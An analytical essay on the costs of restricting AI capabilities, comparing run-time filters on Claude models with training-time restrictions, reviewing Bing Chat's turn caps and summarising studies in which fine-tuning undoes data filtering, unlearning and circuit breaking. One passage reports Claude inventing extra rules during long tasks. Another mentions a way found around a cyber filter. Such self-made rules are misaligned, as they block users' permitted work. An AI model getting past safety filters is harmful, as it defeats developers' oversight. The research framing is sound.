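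If the diverted tasks would otherwise have had the same pass rate as the others, the filters lowered the pass rate on them by 5.2 points. The average loss across all tasks is harder to work out because the published figures are inconsistent. The testers reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which implies an average loss of 1.8 points. But its overall pass rate of 22.0% is consistent with refusing only about 15%, which implies a loss of 0.8 points.

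### Who loses from the filters

Benchmarks full of science and command-line work trigger filters more often than ordinary use does. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The estimated gap on FrontierBench was 20 points. If success in the triggered sessions fell by that much, the average over all sessions would fall by at most 1 point. The 5% figure came from early data, and it may drop if people stop bringing blocked topics to Fable. The lower figure would then understate how much the filters limit users.

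The loss falls mainly on people in a few fields. Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis, another tester, saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. At launch, Fable handed even the question "What is protein?" to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had made the filters broad so that it could release the model sooner, and it has since loosened them.

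How much these users lose depends on the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Mythos scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, so the filters lowered the score by about 1 point with the fallback and 39 without it. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, switching the fallback off changed the score by only 0.2 points.

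Fallback barely lowers the score on GPQA because Opus 4.8 can already answer most of the questions. The gap is larger on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, where Mythos scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. A biologist whose requests all fell back to Opus 4.8 would lose about 6 points. People whose work triggers the filters lose the difference in performance between the two models, and that difference grows if the main model improves while the fallback stays the same.

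Some of the blocked work is harmless. Anthropic reports no separate ProgramBench score for Fable because the cyber classifiers block a category of work that includes rebuilding a program from its compiled form. The benchmark uses open-source programs, and an engineer who has lost the source code of an old program might need to do the same thing. After five episodes, Mythos passed 93% of the hidden tests and Opus 4.8 passed 90%. The engineer would therefore lose about 3 percentage points if blocked requests fell back to Opus 4.8, but couldn't use Fable for the job if those requests were refused.

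These comparisons require access to Mythos, which outside testers don't have. They can compare Fable with and without fallback, but not with its unfiltered version. Testers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also had to search its logs to find out which model had done each task, because the tool recorded switches between models separately from the answers. Anthropic can change the filters at any time, so measurements may soon be out of date.

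Anthropic launched Fable with one hidden restriction, which Understanding AI reports was meant to make answers about building frontier language models slightly worse. After researchers complained, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within days. The hidden version changed the model's capabilities while the model ran, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by signs of distress. Anthropic says the launched version no longer caused those signs, but it gives no figures for the effect on the quality of other answers. The prototypes also suggest that interfering with a running model can do unintended damage, whereas sending a request to another model leaves the first one unchanged.

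### Reducing cyber skills during training

Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them relative to its other skills. The announcement doesn't describe the method.

The finished model, Opus 4.7, was about as good at cyber tasks as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's review of the system card, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, full success rose from 0.8% to 1.2% and partial success from 22.8% to 45.2%. Anthropic's next system card gives Opus 4.7 a lower rate of 35.2% for at least partial success, which would still be an improvement.

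Other skills improved much more clearly. The Decoder reports that accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, and Anthropic describes notable gains in advanced software engineering. The model got worse at one ordinary skill, with its score on BrowseComp falling from 83.7% to 79.3%.

None of these changes measures how much the reduction lowered performance on other tasks, because each is the gain from everything else the developer did minus any loss from the reduction. A coding score that rose by 10 points could reflect a gain of 10 and no loss, or a gain of 13 and a loss of 3. The fall on BrowseComp could equally have come from something unrelated to cybersecurity. People outside Anthropic also can't tell whether the reduction worked, because they don't know how good Opus 4.7 would have been at cyber tasks without it.

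To settle either question, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction. Anthropic does not appear to have published such a comparison, for ordinary coding or anything else. Its later system cards compare each new model with earlier finished models, which differ in many other ways.

The effect of the filters on the same model is much easier to assess. Anthropic ran CyberGym on Opus 4.7 with its cyber filters off and on, and the score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%. On Opus 4.8 it fell from 78.8% to 1.0%. The filters cut the score by at least nine-tenths on both models, while the training effort left Opus 4.7 within about a point of its predecessor. These tests don't cover attempts to trick the filters, and filters give no protection if someone steals the weights. These two risks are the main reasons a developer might want to weaken the model itself.

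### Leaving cyber tasks out of training

Anthropic intentionally didn't train its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. This probably refers to the practice tasks that follow pretraining, since the public internet text used in pretraining contains a good deal about security.

Both models became better at cyber tasks anyway. The table compares them with Mythos 5, with filters off for all three. In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, the model looks for flaws at about 830 entry points in open-source software, without hints, and tries to build an attack from what it finds. In the Firefox test, the model tries to turn known crashes into a working attack. ExploitBench is similar but uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. CyScenarioBench tests attacks with many dependent stages.

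| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz counts, 4 for Opus 5 and 13 for Mythos 5, are too small to establish the gap in exploitation on their own, because two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 5% of the time. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence. In 250 attempts each, Opus 5 produced 131 working exploits and Mythos 5 produced 221.

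The gap may have causes other than the omission of cyber training, because this comparison is not an ablation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, released a little over six weeks apart. Opus 5 sells at half the price, so it may well be smaller. Their training data presumably differ in many respects besides cybersecurity. It also isn't clear how much cyber training Mythos 5 received, and if it received none, the omission can't explain the gap.

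The comparison gives a rough idea of whether leaving out cyber tasks did obvious harm to other abilities. Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, against 95.5% and 80.3% for Mythos 5, and both models reached 93% on ProgramBench. Opus 5 was therefore about equal at ordinary programming, while its rate of working exploits in the Firefox test was 36 points lower. The omission could still have badly damaged its programming if something else made up for it, such as extra effort by Anthropic on ordinary coding tasks. The comparison is also too loose to detect a loss of 1 or 2 points.

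The ability to find flaws survived the omission better than the ability to exploit them, plausibly because looking for a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, which a coding model practises constantly. Building an attack requires tricks for defeating a browser's or operating system's defences, and those tricks come up less often in other work. The chess models trained by Marosi and Antal showed a similar pattern. They learned much about how to reply well to a check from the rest of the game, but only part of the special rule.

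The omission hardly limited Opus 5 in some realistic attacks. UK AISI tested an early version on a simulated company network with weak security, and the model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a result comparable to Mythos 5's. AISI judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once they have access. Skill at writing new exploits matters less on such networks because they contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords.

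Leaving cyber tasks out of training was not enough to keep Opus 5 from becoming good at cyberattacks. Opus 4.8 produced working Firefox exploits in 8.8% of attempts, and two months later Opus 5 did so in 52.4%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general progress. It also put filters on Opus 5, so users face any drawbacks of the omission as well as those of the filters.

A training-time restriction might still be worthwhile if it let a developer use milder filters. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable's. But the main change was to allow searching source code for flaws, which Opus 5 does nearly as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic's stated reason for allowing it is that the skill helps programmers write secure code, not that Opus 5 lacks the skill.

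Anthropic can exempt approved security workers from Opus 5's filters, but the model underneath still produces far fewer working exploits than Mythos 5. If missing training caused this gap, it makes the model less useful to approved testers who need to prove that a flaw is dangerous, which filters alone would not do.

### What developers publish about training restrictions

Other developers also disclose little. In their 2025 summary of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues noted that some companies, including OpenAI with its open-weight gpt-oss models, reported filtering training data for safety. None described its method, how much data it had removed or how the filtering affected the model's abilities.

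The gpt-oss weights are public, so anyone can measure what the models know, but only a developer with the original data can train an unfiltered version to compare them with.

The remark still seems to hold for Anthropic's models from mid-2026. The cards for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 all mention data cleaning and filtering, "including deduplication and classification", in nearly the same words. This could equally mean removing spam or dangerous knowledge. For the later Claude Fable 5.2, the publicised figure again concerns filters at run time. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that Anthropic saw about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published anything comparable about the training data of the 5.2 models.

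Companies do sometimes publish such comparisons for research models. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported their filtering methods and the effects on weapons knowledge and general skills. But they trained medium-sized models for the experiment, so the results can't show how a restriction affected a product many times larger.

One reason for the lack of published results is that a matched run is expensive and would take up computers the company could use for its next model. Outsiders haven't filled the gap because few universities or non-profits can afford to study pretraining at all. But expense is a weaker excuse when the restriction comes late in training. If Anthropic left cyber tasks out only after pretraining, it could start from the pretrained model and repeat just the later stages with those tasks included.

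O'Brien and colleagues suggest two other reasons: companies don't want competitors to learn how they train their models, and they fear copyright lawsuits over their data. Security is another, because people could learn from a filter's list of terms which dangerous material the developer knows about, and perhaps how to write text the filter would miss. O'Brien and colleagues could be fairly open because they removed harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but a company that filters real weapons information has more reason for secrecy.

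These are good reasons to keep a method secret, but they apply much less to its effect on performance. An attacker would learn almost nothing from reading that leaving out cyber tasks lowered a coding score by half a point, and the figure wouldn't reveal which books or websites were in the training data. Competitors could use the result, but a safety-minded company might want them to know that a precaution barely lowers performance.

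Anthropic has already published figures on how its filters affect performance without revealing how to evade them. It reported Mythos's and Fable's scores side by side, including the 3.7 points that Fable lost on Terminal-Bench, and the number of FrontierBench trials that the filters interrupted for Opus 5 and Fable. Similar figures for a training restriction would help customers choose between models and help other developers decide whether to adopt the precaution. They would also show whether the restriction had reduced the dangerous skill at all. For Opus 4.7, both that reduction and the loss of useful performance are uncertain.

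A company unwilling to pay for a second frontier model could publish results from smaller models trained with and without the restriction. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, would need about 1% of the frontier model's computation. Training each version three times would therefore add about 6%. Small models might not be able to build exploits even without the restriction, so they would provide little evidence of how well it worked. They could still reveal damage to ordinary programming, since much smaller models can already program.

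## How each kind of restriction is undone, and what delay costs

A filter that lowers a score by 4 points does more harm if it stays on for six months than if it stays on for a week. When a restriction turns out to be mistaken, or broader than it needed to be, the total loss depends on how quickly the developer lifts it:

total loss = daily loss × (days to notice + days to decide + days to make the change).

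Suppose a mistaken limit on an assistant creates 1,000 hours of extra work a day for its users. If the developer corrects it with a settings change after a week, users lose 7,000 hours. If the correction needs a new training run that reaches users after five months, or 150 days, they lose 150,000 hours, about 21 times as many. A crude run-time cap could therefore create about 21 times as much extra work per day as a careful training-time restriction and still do no more total harm before the developer corrected it.

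The ratio shrinks if the developer is slow to notice the mistake. If noticing took another 60 days in both cases, the delays would be 67 and 210 days, a ratio of about 3. In practice, a mistake made in training probably takes longer to notice, because the developer has no unrestricted copy of the model to compare it with.

Nobody knows in advance which restrictions will be mistakes. If one in ten is, the expected loss from delay in this example is 700 hours for the run-time limit and 15,000 hours for the training-time one. A developer choosing between them should weigh these losses along with the ordinary drawbacks of each.

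### Raising a cap in steps

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, in February 2023 with no limit on conversation length. Long conversations sometimes produced strange or rude replies. On 17 February the company capped sessions at 5 turns, each a question and a reply, and daily use at 50 turns. To justify the cap, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

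The 1% figure doesn't help much in judging a five-turn cap. If each turn counts as two messages, a 50-message conversation has 25 turns, and the post gives no figure for conversations of between 5 and 25 turns, which the cap also cut short. Many users asked for longer chats, and less than a week later Microsoft Bing's *The new Bing and Edge* announced limits of 6 turns per session and 60 per day. The session cap rose to 10 on 8 March (Digital Trends, *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again*, 2023), then to 15 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*), and on 1 June to 30, with 300 turns per day (Okemwa, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

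The cap rose sixfold in 104 days. Changing the cap takes almost no time, so most of the delay must have gone into deciding. A Microsoft executive credited the March increase to engineers' steady progress on quality, which suggests that Microsoft was waiting for the product to improve before raising the cap. The one-week correction in the example above is therefore optimistic for a limit that exists because of a real fault.

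Raising the cap in steps still reduced the loss early, since users had twice the original session length after 19 days. It also let Microsoft watch what happened at each level. A small drawback of a cap that is easy to change is that it can change by accident. Digital Trends reports that Bing's session limit once fell from eight back to six, which a Microsoft executive called a regression.

Lifting a limit on memory may not restore everything at once. If the developer pauses an assistant's memory for a week but keeps the old notes, users lose that week's benefit and whatever the assistant would have recorded during it. If the developer deletes the notes, users also lose some benefit while the assistant builds up new ones. If the new notes improve steadily and take 30 days to become as useful as the old ones, that loss equals another 15 days of memory. Users would then lose about 22 days'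 worth of memory because of a mistaken one-week pause.

### Replacing a hidden limit and retraining a filter

Within about a day of launching Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic apologised for hidden limits that weakened the model's help with building frontier language models, and promised to make them visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that protest began within hours of the launch, although Anthropic expected the limits to affect only about 0.03% of traffic.

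Critics learned of the limits from a paragraph in a 319-page system card, not from bad answers. Without that disclosure, they could have taken a very long time to notice, since a user who receives a slightly weaker answer has nothing to compare it with.

When Anthropic replaced the hidden filter with a visible one, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new version. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. People can probe a visible filter to find its edges, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The change would slightly inconvenience some people whose requests had nothing to do with frontier models, but it would let everyone see when the filter acted.

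Users remained suspicious after the hidden limits ended, and in November they were still complaining that Claude obstructed long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's reply that it had not trained Claude to sabotage work. Anthropic blamed part of the problem on excessive caution, saying that during long tasks Claude makes up extra rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Users can ask Claude to review those rules, but a proper fix must wait for future versions, and the company gave no date. If the habit comes from training, as the planned fix suggests, it shows how much longer a trained restriction can take to undo, even an unintended one. Anthropic dropped a deliberate run-time limit in a day but needs a new model to correct this habit.

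A much larger restriction followed on 12 June, when the US government applied export controls to the model after Amazon researchers found a way around its cyber filter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July, 19 days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all the older models the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration that had caused the alarm. Switching a model off and on is quick, so the delay came from reviewing the evidence, negotiating and training a new classifier. The new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

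The biology filter took longer to correct. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked, and on 7 August announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several weeks of work. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, made new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. A classifier is therefore slower to correct than a numerical cap, though probably much faster to correct than a frontier model.

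The update came 59 days after launch, and the model had been available for 40 of those days. If the loss to users is proportional to the number of fallbacks, users lost as much in those 40 days as they would in about 267 days under the new filter. After the update, requests that triggered the filter went to Opus 5, a better substitute than the Opus 4.8 used at launch.

Anthropic estimates that waiting for a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It spared most customers that wait by launching with a wide filter and narrowing it afterwards. A developer can't do the same with a filter on pretraining data.

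A limit that is easy to change can still last for months. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyber tasks, though Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. In early testing of Fable 5.2 in November, cyber blocks fell by a further 60% and biology blocks by 40% compared with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But five months after the first launch, the filter still blocked most biology research. Researchers could apply for Mythos instead, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

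### How much retraining a restriction survives

The evidence on undoing training-time restrictions comes from experiments in which researchers act as attackers who have the model's weights and fine-tune them on the missing subject. Developers want this attack to take as much work as possible, but the same resistance would slow down a developer who had removed too much and needed to restore some of it.

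O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers about risky biology. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models resisted the whole attack, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text for just as long. The filtered models learned no risky biology from it, but this training rapidly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous material. A customer who adapts such a model for a harmless purpose could therefore remove the restriction by accident.

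Other tests of removal after pretraining gave similar results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B from which various methods had removed hazardous knowledge. After modest retraining, accuracy on biology and cyber questions rose by 27 percentage points in the model treated with RMU and by 30 points in one treated with a variant of RMU. A few other models recovered very little, but only because the removal had already wrecked their general abilities, so resistance to retraining is a poor measure of success unless the model still works.

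Rathi and Radford's headline figure is that filtering is ten times as robust as RMU, but the advantage depends heavily on the kind of filter. They counted the tokens of medical text needed for each restricted 1.8-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one. Replacing medical tokens with a placeholder took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and leaving those tokens visible without training on them took 3 times as many. Removing whole documents, the more common kind of filtering, took only 1.5 times as many. For larger models, undoing any of the restrictions took a smaller fraction of the computation spent on pretraining, and that fraction fell fastest for RMU.

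*DETER* tested whether suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining makes it harder to restore. Each suppressed model took one training step against medical text after every 50 ordinary steps. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
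| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression during pretraining required about 20 times as much retraining to undo as document filtering alone. The trend with size is less certain than it looks, because the researchers pretrained each model only once and changed the settings for the token filter and for suppression in the last row. In absolute terms, undoing any of the restrictions took little retraining. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the number used to pretrain that model.

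Document filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens here but survived 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The models differed in size and subject, but I expect most of the gap comes from differences between the tests.

*DETER* measures how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can get better at this by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked questions that depend on particular facts. *DETER*'s results support this explanation. It continued the attack on its largest suppressed model to about 16 million tokens, roughly eight times what the model had needed to catch up on predicting text. The model still did worse on medical questions than the one with document filtering alone.

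### What the developer would need to do

These attacks suggest that a developer could correct an over-filtered model without repeating all of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 34 chip-hours, compared with roughly 15,000 for pretraining one of their models. Even if a restriction survived an attack of that size, it might not survive much longer training on all the removed text, which the developer, unlike most attackers, still has. This retraining might take days or weeks, followed by the usual safety training and testing, so the five months in the example could be too pessimistic.

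None of these experiments shows that the repaired model is as good as one trained without the restriction. They stop when the model matches the unfiltered one on a single measure or the attack budget runs out. A developer would also want to know whether related subjects had recovered and whether the extra training had damaged anything else.

A faster, partial remedy for missing facts is to put them in the prompt, where filtered models can use them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a database of the removed material. The company could grant or withdraw that access at once, which would make a training-time restriction partly reversible at run time. The remedy suits virology better than planning, because supplying documents isn't enough to fix a model's poor planning.

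Attackers can supply documents too. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped the models from using dangerous text in the prompt, but it would presumably also stop trusted users from benefiting from text they supply. None of the researchers' models, including those with circuit breaking, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

### Permanence and pressure

The value of making a restriction hard to undo depends on who holds the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters or caps, so only restrictions trained into the weights come with the download. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, resistance to retraining mainly helps if the weights are stolen or if customers can fine-tune the model. A mistake in training takes just as long to correct in either case.

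Making a restriction harder to undo can also increase spillover. In *DETER*'s 521-million-parameter models, starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining instead of at the beginning made it about 18% harder to undo. It also increased the damage to biology by 46%, measured as the rise in loss on exam questions. A restriction can also do much more damage without becoming any harder to undo. An optimiser, the procedure that updates a model's weights, keeps a running record of past updates. When the researchers used one record for both ordinary learning and suppression in their smallest model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. The restriction was no harder to undo, and nearly all the extra loss on medical text disappeared within the first few steps of the attack.

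The case for a permanent restriction is stronger if the developer seems likely to give in to customers. Microsoft first raised its cap within a week of complaints, and Anthropic abandoned its hidden limits in a day, shortly after filing confidentially to go public. Neither company clearly gave up a limit it still thought necessary. Microsoft raised the cap gradually and cited improvements in quality, while Anthropic kept restricting the same requests openly. But a company could just as quickly drop a useful precaution to match a competitor that had none, and a restriction in the weights would at least force it to wait.

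A developer could instead get some of that protection from a rule, such as a 30-day wait or an outside reviewer's approval before anyone loosens a run-time limit. With a 30-day wait, the loss from a mistaken limit in the example would rise from 7,000 hours to 37,000, which is still a quarter of the loss from retraining. Unless someone outside the company could enforce the rule, it would hold only as long as the company was willing to keep it.
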